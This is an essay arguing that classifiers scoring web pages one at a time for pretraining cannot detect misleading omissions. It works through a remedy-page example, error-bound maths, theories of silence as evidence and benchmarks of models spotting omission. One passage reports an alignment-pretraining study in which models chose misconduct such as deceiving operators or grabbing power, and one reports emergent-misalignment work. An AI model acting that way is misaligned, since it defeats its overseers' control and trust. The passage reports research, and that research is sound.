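# Why missing context cannot be detected from a single document

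## What missing context is, and how web documents are scored for training

Missing context is a true fact, absent from a text, that would change what a reasonable reader concludes from it. Suppose a web page about a cold remedy truthfully says, "Of 200 patients who took the tablets, 180 recovered within a week," but omits that 181 of the 200 patients who took nothing in the same trial also recovered within a week. The page contains no false statements, but it misleads most readers into concluding that the tablets work. If they also knew about the untreated group, they would conclude that the tablets don't work.

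This now matters in practice to the people who build language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large collection of documents, its pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. Because there is too much text for people to read, developers have smaller models score each page separately, and they drop the pages with low scores. A score can reflect bad grammar or a garbled table because these are on the page, but it can't reflect the recovery rate of the untreated patients, which the page leaves out.

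### Which omissions count

Media bias researchers have used much the same idea. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave some raters a definition that counts a news article as biased if it lacks important facts that a reasonable reader needs to judge its central claim properly, "even if everything stated is technically true". In one of their examples, an article reports that city spending on administration rose 20% but omits that the city had reclassified the budget category, so the rise is mostly an accounting change. Another reports that crime in a district rose 15% but omits that the police had changed how they count incidents. A third reports that a drug proved effective in clinical trials but omits that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer.

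None of these is a falsehood, so an editor would fix one by adding a sentence and leaving the existing ones unchanged. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, also distinguishes deceiving by fabrication from deceiving by omission. The definition concerns the effect on the reader, not the writer's motive, because readers end up with the same wrong belief either way. The author of the remedy page, for example, may have copied the figure from a leaflet and never heard of the untreated group.

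Harmless brevity is harder to distinguish, because every text omits almost everything. The remedy page also leaves out the colour of the tablets and the name of the hospital, which does no harm. An omission counts only if it is material, meaning that the omitted fact would change the reader's conclusion, and this depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who asks whether the tablets work needs the recovery rate in the untreated group, but one who has already taken them and wants to know when they will be fit for work needs only the figure on the page, that nine in ten recover within a week. The phrase "reasonable reader" resolves this by specifying the question that the text invites, which for a page promoting a remedy is surely whether the remedy works.

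Honest journalism also omits a lot. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions that a model detected in news into eight types. One type, the exclusion of comparative data, fits the remedy page exactly. Another, the simplification of complex issues, appeared more in real news than in misinformation. Because a model identified the omissions, the types are more useful for naming omissions than for counting them. Still, the results suggest that a detector that flagged every omission would flag a lot of ordinary reporting.

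People who build test sets have had to turn materiality into working rules. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), assessors researched each news article on the open web, then wrote up to ten questions that a reader should have answers to. A question was essential if the answer "might change a reader's perception". *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews, the short teasers people see before opening a story. Its benchmark includes only stories that a reader can't interpret properly without answers to questions such as why the event happened, and it excludes plain announcements of dates and places. Both projects relied on material outside the text being judged, either the open web or the full article. Outside material that supplies an omitted fact is called the reference.

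People apply even a shared definition unevenly. Wessel and colleagues had several participants rate the same article using the same definition and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.56 for political bias and 0.18 for context bias. Context bias includes omission, but also lopsided quoting and gratuitous emotional detail, so the 0.18 figure does not isolate omission. One possible reason for the low agreement is that raters who happened to know a missing fact marked the article down, while the rest could not tell that anything was missing.

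### Why a developer might want to score omissions

Some researchers already choose or add pretraining text to shape a model's values and conduct before later training, a practice called alignment pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models from scratch on corpora that differed only in what they contained about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misconduct, such as deceiving its operators or grabbing power. The baseline model chose misconduct 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. On scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI from the corpus helped less, lowering the rate from 45%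 to 31%. The differences shrank after later training but persisted.

If text about AI conduct can shift a model's conduct, then text that misleads by omission might shift its honesty. A page like the one about the tablets could teach a model something wrong about the tablets. A filter for factual errors would pass such pages, so a model could train on millions of them and learn to let readers draw false conclusions without stating anything false.

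This last step is a conjecture. Tice and colleagues did not vary the amount of misleading omission in their corpora, and some evidence suggests that human-written text has a weaker influence than one might fear. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that drive harmful behaviour in four models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates those features and found stories of villains and domination. Further training on these documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The experiment tested brief further training, not pretraining, so it does not settle the conjecture.

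### How the scoring works

Developers mostly use the same procedure, whatever quality they are after. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) traces it to FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset of web pages selected for educational value, and says it has been the dominant approach since then.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Meituan built an English corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with 184.9 billion raw documents and removed exact duplicates, then spam and adult sites. This left 39.1 billion, far too many to score with a large model. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o score a sample of 500,000 documents using a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. The nine qualities included writing, coherence, completeness, safety and educational value. They then trained a far smaller model, with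 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to reproduce GPT-4o's scores, a step called distillation, and used it to score the billions of documents.

By then, hand-written rules had cut the collection to 34.2 billion documents. In the last step, Li and colleagues removed every document that fell below a set value on any one of four scores (writing, coherence, completeness or safety), which left 23.2 billion documents.

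*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) is similar in scale but lets users set the threshold. An open model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million pages in twelve categories. A model with half a billion parameters was then trained to reproduce those labels and applied to 23.6 billion pages. Users can select, for example, mathematics pages of high technical correctness with a database query. The team removed the written instructions during distillation, so the small model receives only the page's text.

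Other projects change the details. In *Gaperon* (2025), an English-French project, the developers used a small classifier trained on 500,000 labelled documents to rank the corpus, then selected the top tenth. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that engineers at the Russian company Yandex trained two classifiers of different sizes and set them in a cascade, where the one that needs less compute passes only some documents to the other. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses no rubric. Its method scores 10 million documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests and trains a classifier to predict that similarity for the rest.

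In the rubric-based pipelines, the large model and the small classifier both receive one document at a time. A per-document classifier is a model that scores each document from that document's text alone. It does not receive the next page on the same subject, or the trial report that the recovery figure came from. The large model also has stored knowledge, the facts held in its weights from its own training, which may include the trial. The small classifier presumably has much less room for such facts.

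The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also describes data selection as a judgement on each individual document. Only two kinds of hand-written rules in its overview compare documents. One removes near-duplicates, and the other checks how common a document's words are in the whole corpus. Neither transfers facts between documents. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) criticises treating documents as independent units and proposes using the links between pages. This takes into account a page's position on the web, but not the content of neighbouring pages.

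### Precision, recall and macro-F1

A classifier can flag pages that are fine and miss pages that mislead, and the percentage of pages it labels correctly doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose that 100 pages out of 1,000 mislead by omission, and that a classifier flags 80 pages, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are misleading, which is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of misleading pages that the classifier flags, which is 60 out of 100, or 0.60.

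It is easy to raise precision or recall at the other's expense. Hojel and colleagues compared two ways of finding mathematics pages, using a set of trusted sites as the target. A simple word-based classifier with a low threshold recalled 98.5% of the target pages but kept 47.9% of the crawl. A filter on their subject label recalled 98.0% and kept only 0.5% of the crawl. *LittleLearner* (2026) shows the opposite trade-off from the word-based classifier. Its filter is meant to admit only text at the level of the first years of school. In tests it let through almost nothing harder, but it kept only 35 to 42% of the suitable documents.

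F1 combines the two measures into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary classifier's F1 on the misleading pages is therefore 0.67. It correctly passes 880 of the 900 fair pages and wrongly passes 40 misleading ones, so its F1 on the fair pages is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.82, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A classifier that never flagged anything would label 90% of these pages correctly, but its F1 on the misleading ones would be 0 and its macro-F1 only 0.47.

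### Omission in published rubrics

Rubrics for web text often use words such as "complete" and "missing", but mostly to describe damaged pages. The rubric from Idahl and colleagues is about 8,000 words long and covers 18 properties. For "content integrity", an annotator checks that the document has a beginning, a middle and an end and does not break off, so the page about the tablets could get the top grade. Hojel and colleagues have a category called "missing content", with labels for cut-off paragraphs, "click here" references and absent figures or tables, and *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) adopts the category in the same sense. The completeness score of Li and colleagues also appears to concern damaged text, since they introduce their model-based filter as a remedy for incomplete passages, among other things.

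The small classifier had trouble with even this visible kind of damage. Hojel and colleagues measured each model's agreement with two stronger models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For missing content, the large labelling model scored 0.66 on a random sample of pages and the small classifier scored 0.48.

Rubrics for accuracy come a little closer to scoring missing context. In Hojel and colleagues' "technical correctness" category, the grades "partially correct" and "mostly correct" mention omissions as well as errors. The rubric in *Introspective X Training* (2026) includes a score from 1 to 5 for "fact density/accuracy", which a language model assigns after reading the document. Neither scheme gives the annotating model a reference to compare the document with, so the model can detect a missing fact only from hints in the text or from what it learned in training.

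Coders who label propaganda start from what a text asserts. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists scorers for educational value, style, expertise, readability, reasoning, toxicity and privacy, among others, but none for honesty or omission.

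A developer could add an item on omission to a rubric, but would need to word it carefully, because language models do the labelling and their ratings are very sensitive to definitions. Wessel and colleagues tried three definitions of context bias on the same articles: missing facts, lopsided treatment of sources, and needless emotional detail. Switching between them moved people's average rating by at most 0.21 points on a six-point scale. For the four language models in the study, the largest shifts were between 0.71 and 0.78 points.

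The closest item in these corpus rubrics is an indicator under "commercial bias" in the rubric of Idahl and colleagues: "Are alternatives/drawbacks mentioned?" An annotator can answer this by looking for drawbacks on the page. A page that lists dry mouth and a bitter taste, but omits that untreated patients recovered just as fast, would be marked yes.

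## The argument: the same text can be misleading in one world and fair in another

Rewording that question would not help the annotator detect that the page is misleading, because the annotator has only the page, and the recovery rate of the untreated patients is in the trial report. A short proof shows that this problem is general.

Suppose the author of the remedy page copied its one figure from a leaflet and knows nothing else about the trial. The untreated patients may have recovered just as often, which would mean the tablets are useless, or only half as often, which would mean they work. Either way, the author writes the same page, word for word. The page misleads readers if the tablets are useless but not if they work, because then the figure for the untreated group would only confirm what readers had already concluded.

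A per-document classifier's output is a function f of the page's text x, so it returns the same f(x) whichever way the trial went. The answer "misleading" is wrong in the world where the tablets work, and "fair" is wrong in the world where they are useless, so the classifier errs in one of the two worlds, however large it is and however many labelled pages its developers trained it on. Randomizing the answer doesn't help, because a classifier that answers "misleading" with probability r errs with probability r in the world where the tablets work and 1 − r in the world where they don't, and these add up to 1. The proof assumes that the classifier is the same in both worlds.

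Both worlds can exist on the web at the same time. The web has pages on thousands of remedies, and two of them could carry the same sentence with different brand names, one for tablets that work and one for tablets that don't. Unless the classifier has learned something about the brands, it has no basis for scoring the pages differently.

### The lowest possible error rate

Developers don't need a classifier that is right in every possible world, only one that is usually right in this one. Let p be the chance, given the text, that it leaves out a material fact. Labelling the text "fair" is then wrong with probability p, and labelling it "misleading" is wrong with probability 1 − p. The better label errs with probability

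min(p, 1 − p)

and no classifier that receives only the text can beat this. If 30% of the pages with a certain wording mislead, the best label for all of them is "fair", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

Over a whole corpus, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) across the documents, which statisticians call the Bayes error. Suppose that 1,000 pages fall into three groups:

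| Pages | p | Misleading pages | Best label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 10 | fair | 10 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 80 | fair | 80 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 70 | misleading | 30 |

The best classifier makes 120 errors, an error rate of 12%. It flags 100 pages, 70 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.70. But 160 of the 1,000 pages are misleading, so its recall is 0.44. Most of the pages it misses are the 80 misleading ones with p = 0.20, which can't be distinguished by their text from the 320 fair ones in the same group. More training data might help a poor classifier estimate p, but it wouldn't change p.

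A developer who cared more about catching misleading pages than keeping fair ones could flag every page with a p of 0.2 or more. Recall would rise to 0.94, but the filter would discard 350 fair pages to remove 150 misleading ones.

Further information helps by splitting the groups. For the 400 pages with p = 0.20, a classifier that could also read each page's trial report could tell the 80 misleading pages from the rest, eliminating all 80 errors. Weaker information may not reduce errors at all. A clue that split the 400 pages into 200 with p = 0.3 and 200 with p = 0.1 would leave "fair" as the best label for all of them, so there would still be 80 errors. A clue that split them into 100 pages with p = 0.65 and 300 with p = 0.05 would make "misleading" the best label for the 100 and cut the errors to 50.

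### Silence as evidence

The author who copied the leaflet knew of nothing to disclose. Other authors do know of an adverse fact, and some would mention it. What they write therefore depends on whether such a fact exists, so a document that mentions none is some evidence that there is none.

Suppose that an adverse fact exists for 20% of remedies, and that authors stay silent about it half the time. Where there is no adverse fact, authors have nothing to mention and are always silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an adverse fact, given silence, is

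(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Suppose 1,000 pages each describe a different remedy, and 200 of those remedies have an adverse fact. Authors disclose it on 100 pages and omit it from the other 100. The remaining 800 pages have nothing adverse to disclose, so 100 of the 900 pages that mention no adverse fact are misleading. If authors omitted adverse facts only 5% of the time, 10 of 810 such pages would be misleading, a probability of about 0.012.

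Both probabilities are far below one half, so a classifier that minimises errors labels every silent page "fair". It misses every misleading one, all 100 with the half-silent authors or all 10 with the candid ones. Its accuracy on silent pages would be 89% or 98.8%, the same as if it had labelled them without reading them. Candid authors write fewer misleading pages, but those pages are no easier to find. Even if authors never disclosed an adverse fact, the probability that a silent page is misleading would be only 0.2, and the classifier would still label every page "fair".

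According to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, people may infer from silence that a claim is false if they can say, "If it were true, I would have had good evidence for it by now" (as paraphrased in *Inference from absence*, Wallach 2019). Goldberg calls this epistemic coverage. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup 2013) lists five conditions from his account. Roughly, a source must exist, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for a report to appear, the source must have stayed silent, and the person drawing the inference must be someone a report would have reached.

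Someone who follows the news every day probably meets all five conditions for a large earthquake in their own country. A per-document classifier rarely meets the last condition, because it doesn't receive a medical journal's report on the untreated patients, however reliable the journal is. When something goes unmentioned, the classifier can only determine that the page's own author didn't mention it.

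How strongly that silence counts as evidence depends on how likely the author was to mention the fact. The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks this down into three questions for historians, which Milstead sets out in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). They ask whether the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, whether the author would then have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived for historians to find. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that historians would now have the evidence if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 0.5 to 0.79, but if each is 0.67, the probability rises only to 0.59.

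Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. This argument relies on the silence of two authors, Papias and Eusebius, so the method multiplies six probabilities instead of three. If each is 0.6, the silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

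A lot of web writing has a similar history. A trial report becomes a press release, which becomes a news story and then a blog post, and at each step a writer may drop the figure for the untreated group. The figure's absence from the blog post is therefore very weak evidence about what happened in the trial.

Wallach measures the strength of an inference from absence as the probability of finding nothing if the thing never existed, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it did. For authors who omit an adverse fact half the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.5, or 2. For the candid authors, it is 1 / 0.05, or 20. For the author who copied the leaflet, it is 1, so silence is not evidence that there was no adverse fact.

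Wallach's own figures are about 1.1 for a rare fossil, which a search would probably miss even if it existed, and about 5 for a careful excavation of a settlement. The settlement figure is higher because people who live somewhere for a generation leave many objects behind. So archaeologists do draw conclusions from finding nothing. In the early 1930s, excavators at the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, which convinced many scholars that the events the Book of Joshua places there did not happen.

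But authors choose what to write, whereas people leave broken pots behind without deciding to. Wallach agrees with McGrew that silence in historical texts is usually weak evidence, although in principle it could be arbitrarily strong. Web pages surely resemble historical texts more than excavations in this respect. Documents with required entries, such as trial registry records, are the exceptions.

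### When silence is a bad sign

In these calculations silence was reassuring, or at worst neutral, because the only thing an author could have mentioned was bad news. Silence is a bad sign when an author would have reported any good news. A company whose tablets doubled the recovery rate would surely print the comparison with untreated patients, so readers have reason to be suspicious of a company that prints only the recovery rate for treated patients.

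The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out an extreme version of this in separate papers in 1981. Suppose that tablets raise the recovery rate by 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 percentage points, all equally likely, and that every seller knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 20 points. Sellers with 30 or 40 points therefore gain by publishing their figures. Once they do, the average among the remaining sellers is 10, so those with 20 publish too, and the average falls to 5. Then those with 10 publish, and only the sellers of useless tablets are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. If it continues to the end, omissions mislead nobody, because buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst figure.

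Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has a figure to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that it fails when readers are unsure what the sender knows, a point Ronald Dye had made about company managers in 1985. Suppose that half of the sellers never ran a comparison. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller is untested or hiding a poor result, and they estimate that a silent seller's tablets add about 16 points. Sellers with 20 points or more therefore still publish, while those with 0 or 10 do better by staying silent. Two in seven of the silent sellers are hiding a poor result.

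Most web pages seem closer to this case than to full unravelling, because little on a page indicates whether its author has read the trial report. Some pages clearly come from a seller who must have seen the comparison, and for these p might exceed one half. The best classifier would then flag all of these pages, including those from sellers who left out a favourable comparison to save space, and it would be wrong about a share 1 − p of these pages.

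Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information before receivers acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders anticipated this. Their expectations of receivers' behaviour were accurate on average, and those who withheld more had different expectations from those who withheld less. Readers of a remedy page rarely get useful feedback, because someone who takes useless tablets for a cold usually recovers anyway.

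Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, found that people do draw sensible conclusions from silence when someone points it out. Their 325 participants read dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. Participants took silence on whether the reforms had made the nation richer as a sign that they hadn't, and silence on whether the reforms had worsened the nation's debt as a sign that they had. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and when the question was asked in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than by a journalist in the street.

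These findings are compatible, because participants in Young and colleagues' study adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, while many receivers in Jin and colleagues' study did not adjust theirs far enough. The dialogues also stated that the politician had ignored the question. The remedy page has no such notice, so a reader who has never thought about comparison groups would not notice that anything is missing.

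### Gaps that show in the text

Sometimes a reader can tell from the text alone that something is missing. News reports conventionally include who did what, when, where and why, so a report of a fire that leaves out the location has an obvious gap. Rani, Dalal and colleagues (2023), in *SEPSIS*, applied these five questions to what they call lies of omission. They hypothesised that people may deceive by leaving out the answer to any one of them. They also made extra training examples by masking the answers in a sentence and having a language model fill the blanks.

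Four of the co-authors labelled the 5,100 original sentences one at a time, using categories such as speculation, opinion and distortion. The classifier's F1 score of 0.87 measures how well it reproduces labels of that kind. The score doesn't show that the classifier can find omitted facts, because establishing whether the writers had left anything out would require a reference to compare the text with.

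The remedy page also has a gap of this sort. It reports a recovery rate but no comparison group, which anyone who knows how drug trials work would expect. A classifier could learn to flag every page with this gap. The flag would be correct in both worlds, because the comparison is missing whether or not the tablets work, so it wouldn't show whether the page is misleading.

A developer might reply that such pages deserve a low score in either case, since none of them gives readers good grounds for believing in the tablets. This standard of evidence is defensible, and a per-document classifier could apply it, but it is strict. Most web pages that make a claim probably give little support for it, and many of the claims are true. A filter that enforced the standard would remove accurate pages along with misleading ones.

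Templates also cover only the omissions their designers foresaw. A template for crime reports would include the place and date, but probably not a change in how the police count incidents, which was the missing fact in one of Wessel and colleagues' examples.

Arithmetic can reveal a gap that no template covers. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) discusses a report in the FAZ, a conservative German newspaper, about a poll on the public broadcaster ARD. According to the newspaper, only half of the respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced, while 22% considered them left-leaning. That leaves about 28% unaccounted for. The newspaper had left out the 19% who called the broadcaster conservative, nearly as many as had called it left-leaning. The German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper.

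Subtracting the two printed figures from 100% shows that 28% of respondents are missing, but not how they answered. In the actual poll, 19% answered "conservative" and the other 9% were presumably undecided, so the report is misleading. If 2% had answered "conservative" and 26% had been undecided, the newspaper could have printed the same two figures and the report would have been fair. The two-worlds argument therefore applies again to the missing 28%, although the total rules out some worlds, such as one in which 40% called ARD conservative.

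Menzner and Leidner meant their taxonomy to include only types of bias that a reader can identify from a sentence or paragraph alone. But they concede that cherry-picking, their name for what the FAZ did, may be hard to detect without knowing more about the events. Besides figures that don't add up, they suggest looking for quotations without context, no alternative voices at all, and large differences in the space given to each side.

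These clues, and others in a page's style, may help a classifier even when they prove nothing about a particular page. Pages that sell things probably omit more adverse facts than pages that don't, and they tend to have more testimonials and exclamation marks. If annotators who knew the omitted facts labelled enough pages, a classifier could learn the correlation. Its error rate would fall if the style of some pages raised p above one half.

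But the classifier would be scoring style, not the omission. If someone rewrote the remedy page in the flat prose of a patient leaflet, its score would improve even if the untreated group were still missing. An excited page about tablets that work would score badly. The correlation might not last either, because authors who learn that a filter penalises exclamation marks will find it much easier to delete them than to disclose that their product doesn't work.

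### Text alone and text plus stored knowledge

The proof assumed that the classifier is the same in both worlds. This is reasonable if its weights contain no information about the tablets. But language models learn from text written in the actual world, which may include a published report of the trial. If the trial had gone differently, the report and the model's weights would have been different too. The score is then a function f(x, θ) of the text x and the weights θ. Because θ can differ between the two worlds, the same page can get a different score in each, and the proof no longer shows that the classifier must make an error.

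The text alone is therefore insufficient, but a pharmacologist who remembers the trial can see at once that the page misleads, and a model that has stored the result may be able to as well. The stored knowledge then serves as the reference. The error bound still holds, but p becomes the chance of a material omission given both the text and the model's weights. For a page about a well-known drug, p could be close to 0 or 1 even if it was 0.2 given the text alone.

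A model's stored knowledge can reveal an omitted fact only if the fact was published before training ended, the model retained it, and the model connects it to a page that doesn't mention it. A model is more likely to retain a fact about a famous drug than a city's decision to reclassify its administrative spending. It can also recall facts incorrectly and mark down a fair page because of a trial that tested something else.

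Distillation adds a further obstacle. Suppose that Li and colleagues' rubric had covered omissions, and that GPT-4o had learned about the tablets in training and given the remedy page a low score. The small classifier might have learned from that example to give low scores to pages with the same brand name. But GPT-4o scored only about one in 78,000 of the documents, so its sample would have left out most of the obscure remedies. GPT-4o might have learned the trial results for many of those too, but the small classifier would have had no examples from which to learn them. It would have had to score pages about those remedies based on their style or whatever information was already in its own weights.

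## Tests of models that see only the document

If a model's stored knowledge can replace the trial report, the model should recognise a misleading omission from the page alone. The closest test of this is *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), which collected 2,216 short public messages from 2019 to 2025. Most came from politicians or social media accounts, and professional fact-checkers had examined all of them. The paper's opening example is a post comparing poverty rates under Presidents Trump and Biden. The figures are accurate, but the post omits the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, so readers are likely to credit or blame the presidents for the whole change.

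### Recognising an omission

Annotators who had the fact-check, and the original post where it survived, assigned each misleading message one main mechanism from a list of six, including omission, exaggeration and fabrication. The five models received only the message and a few lines about who posted it, when, where and in what circumstances. They had to choose the mechanism, or "not misleading", and write down what a reader would probably conclude. Their F1 scores for three of the mechanisms were:

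| Model | Omission | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.463 | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.394 | 0.480 | 0.587 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.276 | 0.586 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.275 | 0.341 | 0.147 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0.237 |
| *Giving every message this label* | *0.28* | *0.35* | *0.26* |

The last row is a baseline: a program that always answers "omission". Because 361 of the 2,216 messages mislead mainly by omission, it would have a precision of 0.16, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.28. No program could expect a higher F1 without reading the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-VL-8B matched this score, and Gemma-4-12B fell far below it. The models may still have some ability to detect omission, since a model that rarely uses a label gets a low F1 even if it is usually right when it does.

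All five models recognised exaggeration better than omission, and all except Qwen3-VL-8B also recognised fabrication better than omission. Yi suggests that some mechanisms leave signs in the wording or the numbers, while others depend on information outside the message. Fabrication doesn't fit this explanation well, because nothing in a sentence shows that the event it describes never happened. The models may recognise fabrication because invented stories sound outlandish, or they may remember the debunking. Every model scored even lower on misattribution, where the missing fact is who really said something, than on omission, although misattribution is also the rarest of the six mechanisms.

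The models did much better at describing readers' conclusions. Between 84% (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 97% (Claude Fable 5) of their descriptions fully matched the reference in meaning. So the models could usually state the conclusion but often failed to recognise that an omission lay behind it. However, the input made the conclusion easy to state. In one example, the governor of West Virginia, Jim Justice, posts that credit card debt has passed $1 trillion for the first time. The context given to the models explains that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies and connected the debt to "Bidenomics", which almost states the conclusion.

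These scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from the missing evidence, because Yi did not run the same models with the fact-checks. Some of it surely comes from the categories. The poverty post leaves out the pandemic, but it also invites an unsupported inference about what the presidents caused, and "unsupported inference" is another of the six mechanisms. A model that chose that category could lose the point even if it had noticed that the pandemic was missing. A model could also choose "omission" correctly without knowing what was omitted, because the test never required it to name the fact.

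GPT-5.6 Sol also helped make the test. It read the fact-checks and drafted the evidence and labels, which people then checked and corrected, so its scores may partly reflect agreement with its own drafts. Its F1 for recognising messages meant to persuade was 0.966, compared with 0.614 for the next best model, but its F1 for omission was only 0.276. Without the fact-checks, it could not reproduce many of the omission labels it had drafted with them. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a model's performance with and without evidence, but the comparison is rough because people had revised the drafts and the model ran at a lower reasoning setting during the test.

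A filter for pretraining data mostly has to tell misleading pages from fair ones, and this test barely measures that ability because only 63 of the messages were not misleading. Claude Fable 5 had the best F1 on the fair messages, 0.393, and the other four models scored below 0.19. A model that labels everything misleading makes few errors on a collection where nearly every message misleads, but on the web it would discard many good pages.

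An earlier study tested its models both with and without added context. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models, the newest from early 2025, to reproduce the grades that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to about 6,100 political claims. Several of these grades concern omission. A "half true" claim, for instance, leaves out important details or takes things out of context. Given only the claim and its source, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.26, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 0.38. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, both reached about 0.9. But the summaries included PolitiFact's grade, which the models could copy, so the higher scores don't show how well the models would weigh an omitted fact if they were given the fact without the grade.

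### Checking claims from memory

Ordinary fact-checking allows a cleaner comparison, although it tests whether a claim is true, not whether it omits something. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark from language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. They split the answers into single claims, and annotators used preselected web pages to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, then judged 1,738 claims.

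The experiment crossed three levels of context with four levels of evidence. The narrowest context was the claim alone, the next added the date as of which to judge it, and the widest also added the original question and the full answer. The date changed scores by at most 0.063. The macro-F1 scores for the narrowest and widest contexts were:

| Evidence | Claim alone, open models | Claim alone, commercial | Full answer, open models | Full answer, commercial |
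|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.54–0.59 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69–0.75 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.71–0.75 |
| The page containing it | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.71 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.32–0.39 | 0.69 |

With the claim alone, every model scored above the 0.313 expected from random guessing. Adding the deciding passage raised the score by 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 0.22 to 0.27 for the others. Part of that gain comes from how the claims are labeled. Almost a third are labeled "not enough information", which describes the preselected pages, and a model can't determine what those pages lack without seeing them.

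Showing the models the full answer around a claim did not make up for missing evidence. It barely affected the commercial models, but without evidence it lowered the open models' performance to about the level of random guessing. Even with the deciding passage, adding the full answer raised the share of claims that one open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for its own claims.

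This is a concern for per-document classifiers, which always process a claim within the document that contains it. The classifiers in data pipelines are even smaller than the models Niwa and colleagues tested, but they may not have the same weakness, because developers train them for their task, whereas the tested models received only instructions.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, avoided the problem with the third label by using only two, supported and refuted. They gave five open models claims from three datasets, first alone and then with the evidence that settles them:

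| Dataset | Correct from the claim alone | Correct with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

On FEVEROUS, where guessing would get about half the claims right, the models did only a little better than that from memory but much better with the evidence. On HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, they did poorly with or without the evidence, so lack of evidence was not their main problem. ClimateFEVER's claims are about climate change, which the web covers heavily. Evidence barely helped the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, on those claims. It got 83% right from memory and 84% with the evidence.

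### Whether a large enough model already knows

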